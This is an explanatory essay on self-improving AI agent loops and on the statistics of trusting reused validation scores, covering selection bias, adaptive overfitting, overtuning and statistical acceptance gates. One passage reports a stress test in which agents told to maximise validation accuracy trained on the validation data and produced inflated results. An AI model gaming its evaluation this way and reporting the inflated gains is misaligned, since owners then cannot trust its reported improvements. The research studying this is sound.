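### The assumption behind the score

Zhang and colleagues assume that coding skill carries over to self-modification. If it does, a coding benchmark can serve as the agent's whole environment. The agent gets better at rewriting itself by fixing bugs in other people's code, and its rewriting needs no separate test.

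The design makes the assumption easier to satisfy. Before the parent starts work, o1 chooses the change and describes it as a GitHub issue, so the parent's job closely resembles a SWE-bench task. Self-improvement also involves working out why an agent fails and which change would help most. Here o1 does that work, and neither o1 nor its prompt changes during the run, so a better benchmark score gives no reason to expect better diagnosis.

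### The machine outside coding

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine meant for any kind of task. The paper gives poetry as an example of where the assumption that an agent improves at self-modification as it improves at its task should fail, because there is no reason to expect an agent that learns to write better poems to become better at editing its own code.

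Their system splits the work between a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. Both are part of one program, the hyperagent, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of it, including itself. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left, then decides what to change. The system still keeps an archive, and the rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stay fixed.

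Zhang and colleagues tested the original machine and the new one on paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns to move. During the search, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. They ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run, and the table gives median test scores.

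| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The original machine gained nothing in a typical run, and its score for paper review was zero. The starting agent also scored zero on that task because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5 if the set contained as many accepted papers as rejected ones. So in most runs, the original machine failed to make even a simple repair in 100 iterations. The confidence interval for its score runs from 0.0 to 0.510, so at least one run probably did fix the format.

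The likely cause is the fixed diagnosis prompt, which is written for improving a coding agent. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for the new tasks, the same machine made large gains, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the original method needs human instructions suited to each domain. It is weaker evidence against selection by task score, since the customised machine improved while still choosing its parents that way.

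Hyperagents almost always produced reward functions that made the robot jump, while the customised machine often produced ones that only made it stand up tall.

Being able to rewrite the meta agent gave no clear advantage on Polyglot, where the original assumption is most plausible. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, a gain similar to the original machine's.

### Measuring the ability to improve

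*Hyperagents* also includes a direct test of improving ability. The researchers freeze a meta agent $M$, give it a starting task agent $A$, and let it generate up to $k$ new task agents. If $A_k^*$ is the new agent with the best validation score, then

$$\mathrm{imp@}k = S(A_k^*) - S(A),$$

where $S$ is the score on separate test tasks. Because $M$ stays frozen, the result measures how good it already is at improving agents.

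The test domain was grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, which none of the agents had done before. The researchers took agents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics and gave each of them 50 iterations. Hyperagents and agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine both started at a median score of 0.0, so their initial scores did not predict which would improve. The hyperagents gained 0.630, while the Darwin Gödel Machine agents gained 0.0.

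To find where the benefit came from, Zhang and colleagues transferred the two halves of the hyperagent separately. The transferred meta agent, which modifies agents, gained 0.620 when paired with an untrained task agent. The transferred task agent gained 0.100 when paired with an untrained meta agent, although the interval for that gain extends up to 0.560. Most of the benefit thus came from the meta agent.

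The code suggests how this part had improved. One hyperagent had written itself a tracker that compared scores across generations. It also kept a memory of earlier findings. In one entry, it wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh and that a slightly less accurate one was better balanced, and it planned to combine them. In a later entry, it wrote that a change had gone too far, making the reviewer accept 94% of papers.

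The untrained task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 came from learning to format them correctly. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank in longer runs. After 200 iterations with full self-modification, Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents reached 0.640 with earlier experience and 0.610 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have made improvement faster, but there is little sign that it raised the final score.

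The researchers chose which agents to transfer by how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, not by the agent's own score. They gave less credit for improvements that took many generations.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) base the search method in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* on the same idea. They argue that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a weaker agent may have descendants that end up scoring higher. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, where metaproductivity means an agent's capacity for further self-improvement.

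Their measure looks at an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. For an agent $a$ in the current family tree $T$, clade-metaproductivity is

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\,a)} U(a')\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the search procedure, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that tree, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate on the tasks. The formula gives the expected $U$ of the best agent in the clade. This version assumes that the search can identify its best agent when it finishes.

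Wang and colleagues connect this measure to Schmidhuber's original machine. They prove that a loop that knew the exact value of CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs are free and every self-modification costs the same. The reason is that the Gödel machine must choose between keeping the parent and switching to the child, and the better choice is the one whose line can be expected to end higher. A real loop can't see the final tree, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP from the results so far:

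$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{pass}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{pass}}(a)+n^C_{\text{fail}}(a)}.$$

The two counts cover every task that $a$ or any of its descendants has attempted. The machine picks a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution that is centred near its family's pass rate and is wider when there are few results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Little-tested families therefore still get some chances. The draws become less random as the budget runs down.

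The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, usually to an agent with a good record of its own, so weak agents get few of the tests. Strong agents therefore have more influence on their family's pass rate, which brings the estimate closer to the maximum in the definition. The machine limits the number of agents to the number of completed tests raised to the power 0.6, which is about 55 agents after 800 tests.

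### A small family tree

Suppose an agent fixes 24 of 60 bugs and produces two children. Child A adds a long list of special cases to the main program and fixes 30. Child B splits the main program into small modules, which makes it easier to edit, and fixes 27. Each child then produces two children of its own, which attempt the same 60 bugs.

| Agent | Own score | First child | Second child | Family pass rate |
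|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30/60 = 50% | 22/60 | 20/60 | 72/180 = 40% |
| B | 27/60 = 45% | 28/60 | 29/60 | 84/180 = 47% |

A greedy search returns to A, which still has the highest score in the tree, even though both of its changes to itself did harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula also gives A a higher weight as a parent than B, 0.17 against 0.13. The formula divides both agents' weights by three because each has two working children, but it doesn't use those children's scores. Ranking the agents by family pass rate instead would put B ahead of A.

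The search then continues until the budget runs out. None of A's later children beats A, but a grandchild of B fixes 36 bugs. The best agent in A's family ends at 50%, and the best in B's family ends at 60%. B was the better parent, although it fixed three fewer bugs than A.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could also have found that grandchild. Its formula gives most of the probability to agents without children, and B's two children have the highest weights in the tree, at 0.42 and 0.46. This preference lets it select agents outside A's family, but the formula would reduce A's weight just as much if A's children had been excellent.

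Such rankings are also uncertain. With 60 bugs per agent in the example, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The family pass rates are based on three times as many results, so they are more reliable, but a seven-point gap between them could still be due to chance.

### What the correlations support

Wang and colleagues tested their objection on real searches by the two machines and by SICA, the agent from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which always builds on its best version so far. After each search finished, they found the best score that any descendant of each agent in the tree had reached, leaving out agents without descendants. They then calculated how well the measure guiding the search had predicted those scores.

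SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use an agent's own score as their guide. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the family pass rate would have included the result it was meant to predict, so Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant. In the small tree above, they would use the 28 from B's first child to predict the 29 from its second.

| Method and guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
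|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, family record | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more test results. All the correlations for own scores are positive, so higher-scoring agents tend to have better descendants. But squaring the correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variation in how well its best descendant did, while the family record accounts for 26% to 76%.

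These figures probably overstate the mismatch. An agent's score on a few dozen tasks is noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlation even when the true abilities match closely. The family record averages more results, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data. The figures also come from three different trees, one for each method, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well agents' own scores would have predicted descendants in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree. Agents in the same line often share a best descendant, so each tree contains fewer independent cases than agents.

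A better guide should also lead to better final agents, but the evidence for this is thinner. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA were each given 800 tests on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, and all started at 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, two tasks ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3%. SICA reached 50.0%, though it ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. On Polyglot, all three started at 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. When Ren and colleagues reran the two machines alongside a method that uses no task scores, the Huxley-Gödel Machine finished 1.6 points ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

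The saving in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot it used 347, compared with 2,385. Much of the saving may come from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from the choice of parents.

A longer run gives some evidence of transfer. After 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 61.4%, up from 53.2%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, a gain about two-thirds as large.

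Other successors from 2026 also direct the search differently. Ren and colleagues describe GEA, which searches over groups of agents; MGM, which shares information between families; and SIFT, which uses a language model to rank proposed code changes. All three still depend on task results at some stage.

Immediate benchmark score is therefore a usable but weak guide to self-improving ability, even in coding, where the two should be most alike. It remains the natural basis for choosing which agent to use, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks its final agent by that agent's own results. For choosing which agent to build on, the evidence favours keeping working agents with lower scores and giving weight to how their descendants perform. Claiming that a system has become better at improving itself requires a test like imp@k, because a search can raise task scores even if its editor never changes.

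Getting descendants' results takes extra work, since the loop has to create and test those descendants first. A new agent has no descendants yet, so its family record consists only of its own score.

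## How far a reused validation score can be trusted

A validation score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, so each comparison between scores contains random error. A self-improvement loop reuses the same sample at every iteration, which gives it many chances to keep a change whose score was too high by chance.

### One comparison

Take an agent that would solve 60% of all tasks of the relevant kind, and test it on 60 of them. With a true success rate $p$ and $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is

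$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{60}} \approx 0.063.$$

The first version's score has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. If the owner tests a second version on 60 other tasks, its score has about the same standard error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 6.3 \approx 8.9$ points. A second version that is truly five points better would then score lower than the first about a quarter of the time.

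It helps to test both versions on the same tasks, because an easy batch of bugs raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds affect such a paired comparison. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the variance of the measured difference as

$$\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n},$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ and $\Delta$ is the true difference between their success rates. If two equally good versions disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error on 60 tasks is 5.8 points. If they disagree on 5%, it is 2.9 points. In the first case, pairing is worth as much as testing on 2.4 times as many tasks, and it costs nothing.

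Pairing also shows that the Python agent's rise from 21 to 27 fixed bugs would be stronger evidence of improvement if it came from six new fixes and no losses than if it came from fifteen new fixes and nine losses. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all six disagreements would be new fixes would then be 1 in 64, or 1.6%, while the chance of at least fifteen new fixes in 24 disagreements would be 15%.

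The agent's own randomness doesn't cancel. An agent that fixes a bug half the time will disagree with an identical copy of itself on that bug half the time. Hu and Tang studied short answers scored by fixed rules, and warn that agents' less predictable runs would add noise. Running each task several times reduces this noise but can't make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### The best of many

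Now suppose a loop produces 80 candidates, as many as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. All of them would truly solve 60% of tasks, and their errors on the 60 validation tasks are independent. Each score is then roughly normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The chance that one score falls below a level $z$ standard deviations above the mean is $\Phi(z)$, and the chance that all 80 do is $\Phi(z)^{80}$. Setting this to one half gives

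$$\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/80} \approx 0.991, \qquad z \approx 2.4, \qquad 60 + 2.4 \times 6.3 \approx 75.$$

The best score is therefore as likely to be above 75% as below it, even though all the candidates are equally good. The selection bias is about 15 points. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, from an average of 6.5 points for the best of four to 11 for the best of sixteen. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks to 240 would halve each of these biases.

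In a real loop the errors are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. The candidates attempt the same 60 tasks and share most of their code. If the sample happens to be easy, all their scores rise together, which doesn't affect their ranking. Only the error specific to each candidate can put one ahead of another. If any two candidates disagree on 20% of tasks, this specific error has a standard deviation of 4.1 points (a variance of $0.2/(2 \times 60)$), and the best of 80 would score about 70%. With 5% disagreement, it would score about 65%.

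Candidates also differ in true quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If $s$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true success rates and $e$ is the spread of the errors specific to each candidate, Hu and Tang estimate the real share of the lead as $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, assuming both are normally distributed. With a true spread of 3 points and an error spread of 4.1, the share is 35%. A candidate that scored ten points above its rivals' average would then probably be three or four points better on new tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 validation tasks, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. The formula's predictions for sets of 8 to 256 tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average.

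Selecting among 80 candidates could easily produce the seven-point gap between the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot score on its search tasks and its score on the full benchmark, but not the machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench.

### When earlier scores shape later candidates

The calculation for 80 candidates assumed that they all existed from the start. In a loop, each candidate depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate the validation score much more. For example, suppose a program starts with random answers to 60 yes-or-no validation questions and gets 30 right. If it changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score, it will score 100% after 60 more queries but still do no better than chance on a new question.

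Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gave an algorithm for reusing a validation set many times with a guarantee against this kind of overfitting. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit one model after another to the same leaderboard. Their mechanism changes the published best score only when a submission clearly beats it. They suggested that overfitting is sometimes a minor problem in practice because researchers who check only whether their latest model is well above the previous best are in effect following the same rule.

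The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than the one for candidates fixed in advance. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), the Ladder's error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for fixed candidates. A randomised version reduces this to nearly six times.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a simpler mechanism and a bound based on description length, the amount of information needed to specify the final model. Before looking at the validation set, write down a list $\mathcal{M}$ of every message that could carry information from that set to the search. Given the training data, each message $m$ leads to one particular model $h_m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

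$$\left|\hat{R}(h_m) - R(h_m)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on $n$ validation examples and $R$ is the true error rate. The bound holds however cleverly the search used the messages, because it covers every model they could have led to. A long search is safe if it draws little information from the validation set.

The one-bit ladder limits the feedback on each submission to a single bit. The owner first sets a maximum number of queries and improvements. Each time the agent submits a model, the mechanism scores it on the validation set without showing the score. If the model beats the best so far, it becomes the new best and the agent receives a 1. Otherwise the agent receives a 0. The search ends when it reaches either maximum.

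With 50 queries and up to seven improvements, the possible messages are easy to count. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the $j$th improvement, all that can vary is which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining $j-1$ improvements, so there are at most $N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. Dividing an error probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements gives a margin of

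$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 N_j \times 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

At the first improvement $N_1 = 1$, and at the seventh $N_7$ is about 14 million.

| Validation examples | Margin at the first improvement | Margin at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
| 60 | ±22 points | ±43 points |

With 60 tasks the guarantee is almost useless. A system that scores 60% at the seventh improvement could have a true success rate anywhere from 17% to 100%. To reduce the margin at that improvement to five points, the owner would need about 4,400 tasks. These are worst-case margins, and much of their width comes from the small sample. Under the same formula, even a single candidate with no reuse would have a margin of about 18 points on 60 tasks.

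With large sets, by contrast, limiting the feedback greatly reduces the margin. A score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 full scores allow $5{,}001^{50}$ possible score histories. The bound then gives a margin of 21 points, compared with 4.7 for the ladder.

The limit on improvements is just as important as the one-bit replies. The program that changed one answer at a time used only whether its score had gone up, so one-bit replies would have worked just as well for it. But with a limit of seven improvements, its random first submission would have used one, and the search would have ended at 36 right answers instead of 60.

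### How much information good strategies need

Bertran and colleagues then asked how much information from the validation set a successful strategy contains. They ran Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, with tasks including predicting income from census records, classifying images, and training a small language model. Every agent had separate training data, and the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples.

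In the first experiment, an explorer agent wrote training code, received a validation score for each model, and tried to improve on it, sometimes for several hundred iterations. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, about one short sentence. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code or notes. One summary, for an image classifier, gave little more than the network type, layer sizes, learning rate and batch size.

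The fresh agent reproduced 38 of 41 such checkpoints, and the three failures were on image datasets. With a blank summary, the agent did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short messages did carry the information behind the later progress. But the criterion was generous. A reproduction counted if its score was no more than 5% below the explorer's in relative terms, which allows a loss of 4.7 points from 94% accuracy.

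The second experiment replaced the scores with the one-bit ladder, which told agents only whether they had beaten their best result. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues infer that the useful information in a score is coarse, because the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies with clearly different results. On the five classification datasets, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on separate data by at most 1.9 points.

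They also tried to make the method fail. They told agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples. For some datasets, they cut the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and all but 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good sign of overfitting here, but the exploit was crude, and a fresh agent could not repeat it without the validation data.

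### From thousands of examples to a few dozen tasks

These findings may apply to scaffolds because many useful changes can be described briefly. "Add a tool that replaces a chosen range of lines" fits in 32 tokens, and a capable model could build the tool from that sentence without seeing any validation task. A scaffold full of notes about particular bugs would be much harder to compress.

But a short description offers less protection when there are fewer validation tasks. Choosing one of 80 candidates takes just over six bits of information, which is negligible with 5,000 examples but enough with 60 tasks to produce the 15-point selection bias in the earlier calculation. The reproduction test is also less useful with few tasks. If a loop writes 80 short instructions and keeps the one that scores best on 16 tasks, anyone can copy that instruction, run it on the same 16 tasks, and get much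 the same lucky score.

Hu and Tang studied almost exactly this kind of loop. A Qwen language model was given its current instruction and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the validation set. The tasks were sorting questions into types, recognising what bank customers want, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 other examples. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one.

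In the main study, whose hypotheses were fixed in advance, the final validation score exceeded accuracy on the other examples by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 64 tasks, close to the Python agent's 60, the score had risen about seven points more than true accuracy by late in the run. The bias was worst in relative terms when the starting instruction was already good and left little to gain. The next table shows the gains in such runs, in percentage points, for the study's own loop and for GEPA, an established tool for improving prompts.

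| Method and task | Reported, 16 tasks | Real, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | Real, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop, question types | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Own loop, bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A misleading score can still guide a search. When GEPA started from a weak prompt for sorting questions, it gained 18.5 points of true accuracy with 16 validation tasks, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. The smallest set gave noisy scores, but testing a program on it took so few runs that GEPA could try about ten times as many programs. In the main study's loops, which tried the same number of proposals whatever the size of the set, a larger set led to better instructions for sorting questions, raising the smaller model's gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. A larger set made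 no clear difference in mathematics.

Reuse may also make a loop more cautious over time. When a candidate wins partly by luck, its inflated score stays on record, and every later candidate has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would block harmful changes, but also real improvements smaller than that inflation. Their results fit this account: with 16 tasks, gains over an instruction that had already won a selection were overstated by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 their model predicted for fresh tasks. However, they did not isolate the cause, and drawing new validation tasks each time did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

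This evidence concerns instructions, only one part of a scaffold, and none of it comes from coding agents. For whole scaffolds, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which evolved scaffolds gained little on held-out command-line tasks. They did no better than running the agent more times on the same budget, although they beat a search baseline on long games. The small gaps found in model training may not hold for a scaffold tuned on a few dozen tasks.

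### When further tuning makes the system worse

An inflated validation score does not harm the system itself if the loop still picks the right candidate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore separates score inflation from what it calls overtuning, the loss that occurs when a search replaces a better version with a worse one that has a higher validation score. The paper studies the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training a model, such as the learning rate.

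Let $\lambda_1^*, \dots, \lambda_t^*$ be the successive versions that held the best validation score, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a version's true error. Overtuning after $t$ steps is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

which is the true error of the current version minus that of the best version the search has held. Dividing by the largest true improvement the search had achieved gives relative overtuning. Suppose a starting agent truly fixes 36% of bugs, a later version 51% and the final one 49%. The search has lost two of the fifteen points it had gained, so relative overtuning is 0.13. A value above 1 means that the final version is worse than the first.

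Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had brought almost no true improvement, because the ratio of loss to gain is unstable there. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In another 10%, the loss was less than a tenth of the gain. But in 10%, the search ended with a worse version than it started with. The collections differed widely, with almost no overtuning in one and severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs in two others.

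One of the two worst collections had 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples per dataset. In its simplest setup, the search trained on 80% of the examples and validated on the rest, so the smallest validation sets had 100 examples, not many more than a typical scaffold loop uses. More data made overtuning rarer and milder, as did repeated cross-validation, which splits the data in several ways and averages the results. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Stopping early helped only a little, perhaps because it also cut off real improvements.

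These results are compatible with those of Bertran and colleagues, whose validation sets were much larger. They give an owner with a small validation set a reason to keep every accepted version, since the last one may not be the best. The validation scores can't show which version is best, so the owner has to test them on tasks that played no part in the search.

### Tests with an error budget

A greedy acceptance gate accepts any change that raises the validation score. In experiments with prompt edits, *PACE* (2026) found that between 30% and 100% of the changes accepted by such a gate brought no gain on a larger set of problems. A stricter gate can reject many false improvements. The simplest one accepts a change only if its lead would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But that limit applies to a single test, so a loop that tests 80 worthless changes on fresh tasks has a $1 - 0.95^{80}$,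 or 98%, chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide one error budget over the whole run. Schmidhuber's machine required a proof that a change was useful, and theirs requires statistical evidence. If the owner accepts a total risk of $\delta$, the $k$th test may use

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

For $\delta = 5\%$, the first test has a limit of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The chance that the run ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most 5%, provided each test is valid given everything that came before it. The candidate that fixed six new bugs and lost none, a result that luck alone would produce 1.6% of the time, would pass if tested first but fail if tested second.

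An ordinary test also becomes invalid if the owner checks the result after every few tasks and stops when it looks good. One of the tests Wu and colleagues describe allows such checks, and it works like a series of bets. The owner starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say half, on the candidate at each task. The wealth grows by half if only the candidate solves the task, falls by half if only the current system does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the wealth isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The owner can therefore check after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

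The drawback is that this requires stronger evidence. The threshold for the first test is $1/0.025 = 40$. Six wins without a loss give only $1.5^6 \approx 11$, and reaching the threshold would take ten straight wins. Fifteen wins and nine losses give $1.5^{15} \times 0.5^9 \approx 0.86$, which is below the starting value of 1.

Both kinds of test need fresh evidence, collected after the candidate is fixed. Wu and colleagues allow new random draws from a fixed pool, but then the guarantee covers only improvement on that pool. If two versions disagree on 20% of tasks and the true gain is ten percentage points, an owner using an ordinary paired test needs more than 150 tasks for an 80% chance of accepting the change on the first attempt, and about 340 by the tenth. A loop with 60 validation tasks has too few even for the first attempt.

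In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust a numerical integration method over 40 rounds and repeated the whole run 2,000 times. They knew the true quality of every setting, so they could count the mistakes.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
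| 5% budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Strict testing removed the errors, but it required about nine times as many evaluations for a gain of two points. The shared budget brought no advantage over a 5% limit for each test, although in a set of simulations it reduced false acceptances from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the final systems were slightly worse because the gate also rejected useful changes.

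Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but in the test it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but not how often it errs. The team no longer counts several of its earlier results as certified improvements.

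*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes such a gate, built on the Statistical Gödel Machine, to control changes to a coding agent's scaffold. The live runs on SWE-bench leave the gate out because it takes too long.

Strict gates don't necessarily lead to better systems either. Hu and Tang compared several with greedy acceptance over complete runs, all on reused validation sets. With 16 tasks, a paired test with a 5% limit ended below greedy acceptance in true accuracy on sorting questions, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Choosing a candidate on half of the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A strict gate makes most sense when accepting a bad change would do serious harm, for instance when the agent is already serving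 customers. An owner who only cares about the final system may do better with a lenient gate, as long as nobody reports its scores as the true gain.

An acceptance rule that guarantees improvement also limits how far a self-improvement loop can go. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that accepts a change only if its gain on previously failed tasks exceeds the largest allowed loss on previously solved tasks plus the possible measurement error. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain, and eventually even fixing all of them would not be enough to pass. Suppose the rule allows an average loss of five points on previously solved tasks, and the combined measurement error is ten points. Once the agent solves about 86% of its tasks, no further change can pass. More evaluation raises this limit by reducing the measurement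 error. Cai and colleagues also propose measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest allowed, which lets the loop confirm improvements beyond the limit.

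## When a held-out set is required and how to divide the tasks

The owner of a self-improvement loop doesn't need held-out tasks if the scored problem is itself the goal and a program can check the answer exactly. But if the tasks are a sample of wider work, the owner needs a sealed test set to support a claim about that work. Choosing between candidates also tends to go better when the system hasn't read the details of the validation tasks.

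### When the scored problem is the goal

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, is the best-known example of a loop that doesn't need a held-out set. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to programs from a growing database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system compiles and scores each changed program and adds only correct programs with top scores to the database.

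*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics. Some of the evolved programs are search routines, and the evaluator runs each one for a fixed time and scores the best mathematical construction it finds. If the problem is to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square, anyone can check an arrangement by counting the circles and confirming that none overlap. An arrangement found by luck is just as valid, so it doesn't matter how many the loop tried. Selection bias can't arise either, because the score measures this arrangement rather than estimating how it would do elsewhere.

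*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by a reliable verifier as strong grounds for belief, but only in fields that have such verifiers. The evaluator must also express the whole goal. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. They would still have had to do this work with held-out tasks, because an evaluator that omits a constraint omits it on every task.

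Some uses of AlphaEvolve fall outside the exception. A rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre has to work on next month's jobs, so the past jobs that produced its score are only a sample. Similarly, a fast sorting program that has passed 1,000 test inputs but has no proof of correctness may fail on the next input.

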